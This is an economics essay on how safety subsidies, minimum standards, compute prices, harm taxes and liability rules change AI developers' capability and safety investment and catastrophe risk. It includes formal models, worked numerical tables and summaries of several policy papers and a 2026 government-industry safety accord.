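A government that knew a developer's exact cross effect still couldn't tell from that alone whether a safety subsidy makes disaster less likely. When capability and safety investment are complements, which is the case the standard theorem suits, the subsidy raises both, and risk can rise or fall. When they are substitutes, the subsidy raises safety investment and lowers capability investment, so risk falls unless the safety work itself makes systems more dangerous.

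### When a subsidy raises risk

Let R(k, s) be the chance of disaster. Suppose for now that capability investment raises it and that safety investment lowers it at any given k, so R_k is positive and R_s is negative. A small increase in the subsidy t changes risk by

dR/dt = R_k (dk/dt) + R_s (ds/dt).

The earlier formulas for the developer's responses were dk/dt = u_ks/D and ds/dt = −u_kk/D. Substituting them gives

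dR/dt = (R_k u_ks − R_s u_kk)/D.

Since D is positive, the subsidy raises risk exactly when

R_k u_ks > R_s u_kk.

The right side is positive because R_s and u_kk are both negative. If the investments are substitutes, the left side is negative and risk must fall. By order reversal, this result holds for subsidies of any size, because s never falls and k never rises. If the investments are complements, both sides are positive, and whether risk falls depends on which side is larger.

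Dividing both sides by −R_k u_kk, which is positive, makes the comparison easier to interpret:

u_ks/(−u_kk) > −R_s/R_k.

The left side is how much capability investment the developer adds for each extra unit of safety investment. The right side is how much capability investment would create as much risk as one unit of safety investment removes. With u_kk = −4 and u_ks = 2, the developer adds half a unit of capability for each unit of safety, so the subsidy raises risk if a unit of safety removes less risk than half a unit of capability creates.

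In the earlier example with a prize of 6k and a shared cost, capability and safety investment start out as strong complements, but a safety subsidy still lowers risk by a wide margin. Before any subsidy, the developer would add 0.74 units of capability for each added unit of safety, while each unit of safety offsets the danger of 3.36 units of capability.

The two sides of the comparison need different evidence. The developer's response depends on its revenue and costs, which an economist could study by looking at its spending. The amount of danger that safety work offsets depends on the technology and includes harm to people whose losses the developer does not pay for.

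### Spillovers in the quadratic model

Safety work with a capability spillover can raise risk even when capability investment stays the same. In the quadratic model, effective capability is C = k + bs. Suppose an index of risk is

C − ws = k + (b − w)s,

where w is the amount of effective capability whose danger one unit of safety work offsets. If b is greater than w, safety work adds more capability than it makes safe. R_s is then positive, and substitutes no longer guarantee that a subsidy lowers risk.

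Using the model's responses of C and s, the index changes by

dC/dt − w(ds/dt) = [(m + b) − w(1 + h)]/D

per unit of subsidy. Risk therefore rises when w is below (m + b)/(1 + h). With the earlier values of h = 1, m = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the threshold is 0.35.

| Danger offset by safety work, w | Risk index, no subsidy | Risk index, subsidy of 0.5 | Change per unit of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.552 | 0.627 | +0.149 |
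| 0.35 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.373 | −0.149 |

The developer makes the same investments in every row, and its capability and safety investments are substitutes. When w is 0.5, the safety work exactly offsets the danger of the capability it adds, so risk falls only because the developer cuts capability investment. When w is between 0.35 and 0.5, the safety work raises risk directly, but the cut in capability investment lowers it by more.

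The next table varies the spillover and keeps m and h the same.

| Spillover, b | Cross effect of k and s | Subsidy raises risk if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.60 |

The subsidy increases capability investment the most for the developer with an alignment tax (b = −0.5), which has the strongest complementarity, yet it still lowers risk for that developer whenever w is zero or more. The subsidy reduces capability investment the most for the developer with a spillover of 1, whose safety work has to offset the most danger for risk to fall.

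The original rule works again if we treat the developer as choosing C and s. At a given C, safety work lowers risk whenever w is positive, and the cross effect of C and s is m + b. If m + b is negative, as in the first row, the subsidy must lower risk. If it is positive, whether the subsidy lowers risk depends on w.

A government could limit its subsidy to work with a small spillover, such as protecting model weights from theft. Without a spillover, w would only have to exceed 0.10. But developers would then have a reason to relabel their other alignment work so that it qualified.

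### Risk compensation

Drivers who wear seat belts may drive faster, which offsets some of the protection. Economists call this risk compensation. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether something similar could stop breakthroughs in AI safety from making AI systems safer. In their model, companies compete to build a new technology, and each faces a limit on how safe its technology can be at each level of performance. A breakthrough raises that limit. A company can then reduce risk while keeping the same performance, or build something more powerful at the same level of risk.

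Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, explains that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it. Competition between AI companies can eliminate that benefit, because a company gains an advantage over its rivals by trading the added safety for better performance. Even without competition, companies take too much risk when other people bear part of the harm and no regulation stops them.

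The benefit remains if developers can't easily improve performance further. A small example shows both cases. Suppose a developer earns p from a system with performance p, which can't exceed 10, and the chance of disaster is p/A, where A measures the quality of safety technology. A careful developer loses all its earnings in a disaster, so it maximizes p(1 − p/A) and chooses p = A/2, if the limit allows it. A less careful developer expects to lose only half its earnings in a disaster and chooses p = A, again if the limit allows it.

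| Safety technology, A | Careful developer: performance | Careful developer: chance of disaster | Less careful developer: performance | Less careful developer: chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 50% | 10 | 83% |
| 16 | 8 | 50% | 10 | 62.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 10 | 25% | 10 | 25% |

The careful developer uses every improvement to raise performance until it reaches the limit. For each unit of A, it adds half a unit of performance, exactly the increase that unit makes safe, so the two sides of the earlier comparison are equal. The less careful developer starts at the limit, so every improvement makes it safer.

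Modeling Cooperation also concludes from the full model that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety. Companies that already care somewhat are further from the performance limit, and only the largest improvements are certain to make them safer. An improvement that also raises the limit restores some risk compensation. If the advance from 20 to 40 in the example also raised maximum performance from 10 to 15, the chance of disaster would fall to 37.5 percent instead of 25 percent.

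In the model of Trager and colleagues, a safety improvement can raise total risk, but only under the assumptions that it helps at every level of performance and that a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions quite restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice. That judgement doesn't apply to the quadratic model, where risk can rise because the safety work itself adds capability.

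Like a breakthrough, a subsidy makes safety cheaper for the developer. But it doesn't improve the technology, so it reduces risk only by changing what the developer chooses to do. Its effect can also depend on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably promote safety when their competitors are nearly as safety-conscious.

### Minimum standards for one developer

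A minimum standard forces safety investment s up to some level, and the developer then chooses the best capability investment k for that level. Each extra unit of required safety changes k by −u_ks/u_kk. A subsidy paid only on s changes k and s in the same ratio, because it doesn't affect which k is best for a given s. A standard and a subsidy that produce the same safety investment therefore produce the same capability investment and the same risk.

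In the quadratic model with a spillover of 0.5, a standard of 0.846 leads to the same investments as a subsidy of 0.5. If w is 0.2, the standard raises risk just as the subsidy does.

The policies differ in who pays. The developer's payoff is 0.31 with no policy, 0.61 with the subsidy and 0.19 with the standard. A standard above about 1.13 would make the payoff negative, and the developer would do better to close. A subsidy could attract developers who would otherwise have stayed out, which might increase total risk even if each developer was safer.

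A standard can also limit risk itself and let the developer decide how to comply. Suppose w is 0.2 and the government caps the risk index at 0.5, down from 0.552. The developer does best to cut capability investment from 0.448 to 0.4 and safety investment from 0.348 to 0.333. It cuts safety work because that work adds more risk through capability than it removes. An official who measured only safety spending would wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

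A cap of this kind needs reliable estimates of risk. Gan calibrates his race model with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judges that these measures would cut the chance of catastrophe in this hypothetical case from 75 to about 40 percent.

### Standards in a supply chain

A weak standard can reduce safety when two firms contribute to the same product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version, the firms choose only how safe to make the product. The developer brings the system to safety level β₀ at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises that level to β₁ at a cost of (β₁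 − β₀)². The product earns β₁, which the firms divide as they agreed beforehand.

If they split the revenue equally, their best choices are as follows.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
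| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so the developer loses revenue if it does less. If the specialist must meet a minimum of 0.40, the developer can do no safety work and still collect half the revenue, because the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.40 by itself. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such range exists for any division of revenue that gives each firm a share.

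The weak standard backfires through an interaction between the firms: it makes the specialist replace safety work that the developer drops. Each firm chooses only one thing, so neither has an internal cross effect.

Standards for both firms prevent this, and in the last row of the table they also leave both better off. Each firm receives only half the revenue its safety work brings in, so on its own it does too little. Under the standards, each firm can count on the other to do more.

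Laufer and colleagues also let the firms choose performance, and the cross effect inside a firm then matters. The firms' costs include a term that makes doing both kinds of work together more or less expensive than doing them separately. If a standard binds and the specialist still invests in performance, each extra unit of safety it has to add changes that investment by −c_αβ/c_αα, where c_αβ is the coefficient on the joint cost and c_αα is the coefficient on performance alone. This is the same ratio as −u_ks/u_kk. With c_αα = 1, the specialist gives up half a unit of performance for each extra unit of safety if c_αβ = 0.5, and adds half a unit if c_αβ = −0.5.

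Firms can also avoid a high joint cost by dividing the work between them. In simulations where a standard applied only to the developer, a very high joint cost led the developer to provide safety and the specialist to provide performance. When the standard applied only to the specialist, the roles were reversed. Someone who looked only at the regulated firm's spending might conclude that the standard had crowded out performance, although the other firm was supplying it.

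Tsoy finds no backfiring in a similar supply chain, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost functions and their treatment of competition and bargaining. Downstream firms' response is an important part of the difference. In Tsoy's model, they make up any shortfall in the provider's work even without a rule, so a minimum below the level of safety they want changes nothing. The provider also bargains over its fees after it has invested, so it earns more if its work has saved the firms money. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two sides agree on how to split the proceeds before either invests.

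In Tsoy's model, a stricter minimum safety standard for the downstream firms raises total safety investment and never reduces the provider's contribution. A minimum standard for the provider never lowers the total either, although the firms buy less data. But strict standards cut profits, and firms may stop using the provider's AI model or the provider may leave the market.

The effect of a safety subsidy in this supply chain depends on which firm receives it. While the downstream firms are still buying safety data, a small subsidy to the provider increases its safety investment but leaves the total unchanged, because the downstream firms buy correspondingly less. A subsidy to the downstream firms raises the total. Once the provider invests so much in safety that the downstream firms buy no data, only a subsidy to the provider raises the total.

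Which model fits better depends on whether the companies that adapt AI systems would voluntarily replace missing safety work. Tsoy's assumption that they would is more plausible for ordinary errors that drive away their customers than for harms to outsiders. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. Neither paper calculates the chance of a catastrophe, so more safety in either model might not reduce that risk if performance also rises.

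### Safety rules that leave speed free

The main American safety agreement between government and developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers controls and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers of oversight, consisting of internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

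The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If companies set their internal standards no higher than their current practice, the standards won't change their safety investment.

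Gan applies his race model to the accord and concludes that it won't slow development. In the model, a catastrophe at any of the three laboratories would destroy the value of all three. Each laboratory decides whether to delay another month by comparing the hazard it would avoid with what it would lose by arriving later.

If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, delaying another month would be worthwhile whenever it cut the accumulated hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. For a laboratory in the race, delay is worthwhile only if the cut is about 0.083 or more. Of this, 0.0025 comes from discounting, 0.005 from the laboratory counting only its own third of the hazard, and 0.075 from its lower chance of winning the commercial prize if it waits. The accord changes none of these amounts.

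In the model, audits could still lower risk by making laboratories do more or better safety work, but laboratories would use part of the gain to move faster. For example, if safety research were twice as productive, the chance of catastrophe would be 44 percent, compared with 32 percent if laboratories kept their original pace. This is partial risk compensation, because laboratories speed up, as complementarity predicts, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

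When every laboratory must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, laboratories use all the rest for capability research and leave none for customers. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance of catastrophe from 53.6 to 4.1 percent.

That comparison makes the common rule look better than it is, because the rule would slow the industry almost to a halt. With safety at its original 5 percent, the best common rule puts 0.06 percent of computing power into capability research, and development that would have taken 18 months takes 69. If the rule may delay development by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, not far below the chance under the 25 percent safety requirement with no limit on speed.

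A voluntary promise to slow down would reduce risk much less than a binding rule. If one laboratory alone adopted the common rule's pace, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. This reduction is about 27 percent of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone.

Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, so the large reward for speed partly reflects that assumption. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller drop in percentage points. The laboratories in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose no revenue when a safety requirement takes computing power away from customers.

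The model also leaves out how audits work in practice. The accord calls for board committees to ensure that companies fix the problems their auditors find. If a company held back an AI model until it had fixed them, the audits would delay the release, and faster safety work would shorten the delay. But the accord doesn't require companies to wait, and it sets no penalty for releasing an AI model before the problems are fixed.

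## Compute prices, risk taxes and liability

Developers use the same chips for capability and safety work, so a higher price for all computing power lowers the return on both and discourages both. A safety subsidy directly changes only the return on safety work.

Governments can lower the price that developers pay for compute with subsidies, or raise it with a tax. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes compute subsidies in two Chinese cities. Beijing gives 100 million yuan a year to firms that run large AI models, and Shenzhen's programme of 500 million yuan a year covers up to half of a firm's compute costs.

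### A price on all computing power

Suppose each unit of capability investment k or safety investment s uses one unit of compute, which costs r. If u(k, s) is the developer's payoff before it pays for compute, it maximizes u(k, s) − r(k + s). At its best choice, u_k = r and u_s = r. Differentiating both equations and solving as before gives

dk/dr = (u_ss − u_ks)/D and ds/dr = (u_kk − u_ks)/D.

If the investments are complements, both numerators are negative, so both investments fall. By Topkis's theorem, this also holds for large price rises. In the earlier example with u_kk and u_ss at −4 and a cross effect of 2, each investment falls by 1/2 for each unit increase in price. With a cross effect of −2, each falls by only 1/6, because cutting one raises the marginal return on the other.

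If the investments are strong enough substitutes, one of them can rise when the price rises. Let u_kk = −8, u_ss = −2 and u_ks = −3, so that D = 7. For each unit increase in price, safety investment falls by 5/7 and capability investment rises by 1/7. The marginal return to safety work changes slowly as s changes, so the developer has to cut a lot of it before the rest is worth the new price. That cut raises the marginal return to capability investment by more than the price increase. If we swap the values of u_kk and u_ss, capability investment falls by 5/7 and safety investment rises by 1/7.

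A price on total compute never raises k + s, so k and s can't both rise. This follows from the same pair of inequalities that showed why a safety subsidy never lowers s.

The effect of a higher compute price on risk depends on how much each investment falls and how much danger each creates or removes. In the quadratic model with a spillover of 0.5, a unit increase in the price lowers capability investment by 0.37, safety investment by 0.85 and effective capability by 0.80. The risk index is C − ws, where C is effective capability, s is safety investment and w is the danger that a unit of safety work offsets. The price increase therefore lowers risk if w is below 0.94 and raises it if w is higher. For the same developer, a safety subsidy raises risk if w is below 0.35 and lowers it if w is higher, so both policies lower risk when w is between 0.35 and 0.94.

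A government could try to charge only for compute used in capability work. With a price of p per unit of k, the responses are

dk/dp = u_ss/D and ds/dp = −u_ks/D.

Capability investment always falls. Safety investment rises if the two are substitutes and falls if they are complements. But developers that use a single pool of chips for both would have a reason to relabel capability work as safety work.

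### Compute prices in a race

Jensen and colleagues study compute prices when developers compete. Each developer buys compute at price r and divides it between performance, k, and safety, s. Its performance is

p = Bk^β,

and the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster are y to 1, where

y = As^α p^(−θ).

Here A and B measure productivity. One percent more safety compute raises the odds by about α percent, and one percent more capability compute raises performance by about β percent. One percent more performance lowers the odds by about θ percent, so a higher θ means powerful systems are harder to make safe.

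A developer's chance q of winning the race is its share of all the developers' performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. If σ is the probability that nobody does and d is what a disaster costs each developer, the payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(k + s).

In the main version, each developer can independently cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. In another version, only the winner can.

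Jensen and colleagues solve the model by computer. The program starts from a guess, finds each developer's best response to the others' previous choices, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They check their claims at many parameter values but don't prove them for all values.

For identical developers, they find that a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

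θ > α/β.

To see where the ratio comes from, suppose a price rise leads everyone to halve both uses of compute. Less safety work multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(−α), and lower performance multiplies them by 2^(θβ), so the odds improve overall when θβ exceeds α. In equilibrium developers don't cut both uses by exactly the same proportion, but the threshold is the same.

The next table shows cases with two identical developers when the price doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Every case has α = β = 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and uses A = 10, B = 1 and d = 0.

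| θ | Capability compute, k | Safety compute, s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.03 → 0.46 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 29.1% → 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 → 0.36 | 0.27 → 0.15 | 28.0% → 30.9% |
| 1 | 0.67 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.13 | 25.8% → 25.8% |
| 2 | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.22 → 0.10 | 20.5% → 17.9% |

When θ is 0.5, the cut in safety compute lowers each developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 27 percent, while the fall in performance raises them by only 21 percent, so disaster becomes more likely. When θ is 2, developers cut safety compute by 55 percent and capability compute by 43 percent. The loss of safety work lowers the odds by a third, but the fall in performance raises them by 76 percent because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. Disaster therefore becomes less likely, though an official who saw only the fall in safety compute would probably conclude that risk had risen.

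Jensen and colleagues don't assume a sign for the cross effect, but their equations usually imply complements. If π is the chance that a developer's own system causes no disaster, the cross effect has the same sign as

q(1 − q) + θ(q + d)(2π − 1).

The first term is positive because a disaster would destroy the prize, so safety work is worth more to a developer that is more likely to win. If π is above one-half and θ is positive, the second term is also positive, because performance creates danger that safety work can remove. The investments are complements in every row of the table, but risk rises in some rows and falls in another.

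A negative θ means that performance makes systems safer. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. When θ is negative, a higher compute price always raises risk, because α/β is positive. If θ is negative enough, investments in performance and safety become substitutes, because performance leaves little danger for safety work to remove. With q = 0.5, π = 0.85 and d = 0, this happens when θ is below about −0.71.

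A negative θ is different from a capability spillover. In this model, safety compute never adds to or subtracts from performance, so the model can't represent alignment work like RLHF that makes a system more useful.

Whether θ is above α/β for real systems is unknown. Jensen and colleagues cite many studies in which performance follows a power law in compute, but far fewer for safety. The answer may also differ between harms. Fu and colleagues' largest Qwen3 model gave fewer harmful answers than the smallest even before safety training, as we would expect if θ were negative. The danger of losing control of a system could still grow with its capability.

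A government can also set different compute prices for different developers. Jensen and colleagues find that if developers would lose a lot from a disaster, making compute cheap enough for one of them brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 1. Its rivals can hardly compete, so it can concentrate on safety. A modest discount can make a safe outcome less likely, because it encourages the developer to race while its rivals can still compete. The result also depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that valued performance for its own sake would have less reason to turn to safety once it was far ahead.

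Jensen and colleagues also consider a developer that gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute. If θ is high, halving the compute price for this developer is safer than halving it for the rival, but giving neither a discount is safer still.

### A tax on expected harm

A tax on expected harm discourages capability investment and rewards safety investment. Let H(k, s) be the expected harm to other people, and let the developer pay a tax of τ for each unit of it. One more unit of k adds h_k to expected harm, and one more unit of s removes h_s. If u is now the developer's payoff after the tax, its responses are

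dk/dτ = (h_k u_ss + h_s u_ks)/D,

ds/dτ = (−h_s u_kk − h_k u_ks)/D.

The terms without u_ks give the tax's direct effect, which lowers capability investment k and raises safety investment s. If the two investments are substitutes, their interaction reinforces this effect, because less capability investment makes safety work more worthwhile and more safety work makes capability investment less worthwhile. If they are complements, the interaction works against the direct effect and can reverse the response of one investment. The table shows the changes per unit of tax when u_kk and u_ss are both −4.

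| Harm added by a unit of k | Harm removed by a unit of s | Cross effect | Change in k | Change in s | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.17 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.83 | −0.17 | −2.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +0.17 | +0.83 | −2.33 |

In the third row, capability investment causes most of the harm, so the developer cuts that investment sharply in response to the tax. Safety work then has less to protect, so the developer cuts safety work too. In the last row, safety work removes harm so effectively that the developer does much more safety work, which makes extra capability worthwhile despite the tax.

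Expected harm falls in every row, and more generally, a higher tax rate never raises H. This follows from the two inequalities used for the safety subsidy, with −H in place of s, and requires no assumption about the cross effect, spillovers or the shape of the payoff. A safety subsidy guarantees more safety investment and a price on compute guarantees less compute, but neither guarantees less harm.

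The difficulty is measuring H. A government that taxes an index of harm can be sure only that the index won't rise. If the index leaves out a danger, the developer may take more of that risk.

The tax can also change the cross effect. If safety work removes more harm from more capable systems, a developer that pays for harm gains more from safety work when its systems are more capable. A high enough tax rate may therefore turn capability and safety investment from substitutes into complements.

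In a race, a harm tax removes only part of the incentive for speed. In Gan's model, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the accumulated hazard by about 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under a common rule on speed. If a tax made each laboratory pay for the two-thirds of the loss that it doesn't count, the racing threshold would fall to about 0.028. The remaining gap between this and 0.0025 comes from competition for the commercial prize.

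Gan splits the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule into the part due to uncounted harm and the part due to the contest. The figures imply that making each laboratory bear the full hazard would by itself close more than 60 percent of the gap if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and about 81 percent if that chance is 25 percent. These calculations include only the laboratories' own stakes, so a tax that also covered the public's losses would slow the laboratories further.

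### A polluting firm

Environmental regulators face a similar choice between taxing harm and subsidizing research. Amir and Rietzke consider a monopolist whose output causes pollution. It chooses how much to produce and how much to spend on research. Research makes output more profitable, for instance by lowering production costs, so the two are complements.

Suppose first that emissions depend only on output. Amir and Rietzke compare an emissions tax, no policy and a research subsidy. The tax discourages output and the subsidy encourages research, so their theorem for comparing two regimes implies that output and research are both at least as high with no policy as under the tax, and at least as high under the subsidy as with no policy.

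The research subsidy therefore never lowers emissions here and usually raises them, because research makes production cheaper but no cleaner. A subsidy for AI safety work would have the same defect if the work made systems easier to sell but no less dangerous.

If research can also make production cleaner, a tax on emissions gives the firm a reason to do more research, just as a tax on expected harm rewards safety work. Amir and Rietzke show that output and research are still at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax, provided that the subsidy rewards each extra unit of research at least as much as the tax does. A weak subsidy might lead to less research than a strong tax. Even when the subsidy produces more research, emissions could be higher or lower, because output is higher too.

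They also compare an emissions tax with an output tax that gives credits for research. The output tax leads to at least as much output and research as the emissions tax if it charges no more for an extra unit of output and rewards research at least as much. The equivalent for AI would be a tax on capability investment with a credit for safety investment. This tax would not require an estimate of harm, but it would also lose the guarantee that harm will fall.

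### Care and activity levels

Liability law makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs. Legal economists distinguish between how carefully someone does something and how much of it they do. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) illustrates the difference with drivers, who can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less.

Under strict liability, drivers pay for all the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires, so a driver who takes the required care ignores the remaining risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make another trip.

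Suppose due care costs a driver 2 per trip and leaves an expected harm of 3 to other people. The benefit of z trips is 10z − z²/2, so the next trip is worth 10 − z. Under negligence, the driver makes trips until the next one is worth 2, which gives 8 trips and an expected harm of 24. Under strict liability, each trip costs the driver 5, so the driver makes 5 trips and the expected harm is 15.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the driver's payoff under strict liability as

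b(z) − z[x + p(x)h],

where b(z) is the benefit of z trips, x is the cost of care per trip, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. The cross effect of x and z is −[1 + p′(x)h]. This is zero at the best level of care, because there the last unit spent on care saves exactly one unit of expected harm. The best care per trip therefore doesn't depend on the number of trips, and liability can raise care and lower activity without either change affecting the other.

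Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *A revised model of unilateral accidents*, drop this assumption and show that when care and activity interact, people may take too much care or do too little of the risky activity if courts underestimate harm. The usual view is that they take too little care and do too much of the activity. The harm-tax table shows how Nussim and Tabbach's result can happen with complements. A lower tax would raise safety investment in the third row and reduce capability investment in the last row.

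If we treat capability investment as the activity and safety investment as care, a negligence rule works like a minimum safety standard. A developer that meets the standard pays nothing for harm, so it chooses the capability investment k it prefers at that level of safety. Shavell argues that courts should require extra care to compensate for not controlling activity, partly because the extra care makes the activity less attractive. But when a developer's capability and safety investments are complements, stricter safety requirements make capability investment more attractive, so this remedy can increase the activity it was meant to reduce.

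Garoupa and Ulen (2024), in *The Economics of Activity Levels in Tort Liability and Regulation*, reply that a negligence rule can include a duty to limit activity. For AI, such a duty might limit how powerful a system a developer may build with given safeguards. A court would then have to judge the right level of capability as well as safety.

Strict liability has the same effect as a harm tax if the developer can pay for whatever harm it causes. A developer is unlikely to be able to pay for a catastrophe. A company worth 100 that causes harm of 1,000 can pay for only a tenth of it, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. A government can collect a harm tax before any disaster, which avoids the problem but requires an estimate of the risk.

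Tsoy analyses liability for ordinary accidents in the supply chain where a provider sells access to its model. Safety investment increases with new liability for accidents that training could prevent. Liability for accidents that no amount of training would prevent acts like a tax on output. It makes the product less profitable, so output falls, and lower output reduces the value of safety work. With β equal to 1, a 5 percent rise in the cost of preventable accidents raises the best amount of safety data by about 2.5 percent. If the developer must also pay for unpreventable accidents, and this reduces planned output by 10 percent, the best amount instead falls by about 3 percent.

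In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the downstream firms to the provider changes neither safety investment nor profits, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

### Policies and cross effects

The table below shows how a single developer responds when it can buy as much compute as it wants and its rivals' choices stay the same. "Rises" and "falls" include no change. The entries assume that the cross effect has the same sign throughout, that capability investment raises risk and that safety investment lowers it. Garoupa and Ulen question the general assumption that more activity always makes accidents more likely. If capability investment made disaster less likely, only the entries for risk in the last row would still be certain, where risk means the harm that the developer pays for.

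| Policy | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety subsidy, minimum standard, or negligence rule that the developer obeys | k rises, s rises; risk can rise or fall | k falls, s rises; risk falls |
| Price on capability compute only | k falls, s falls; risk can rise or fall | k falls, s rises; risk falls |
| Price on all compute | k falls, s falls; risk can rise or fall | At least one of k and s falls, and the other can rise; risk can rise or fall |
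| Tax on expected harm, or strict liability that the developer can pay | k falls or s rises, or both; risk falls | k falls, s rises; risk falls |
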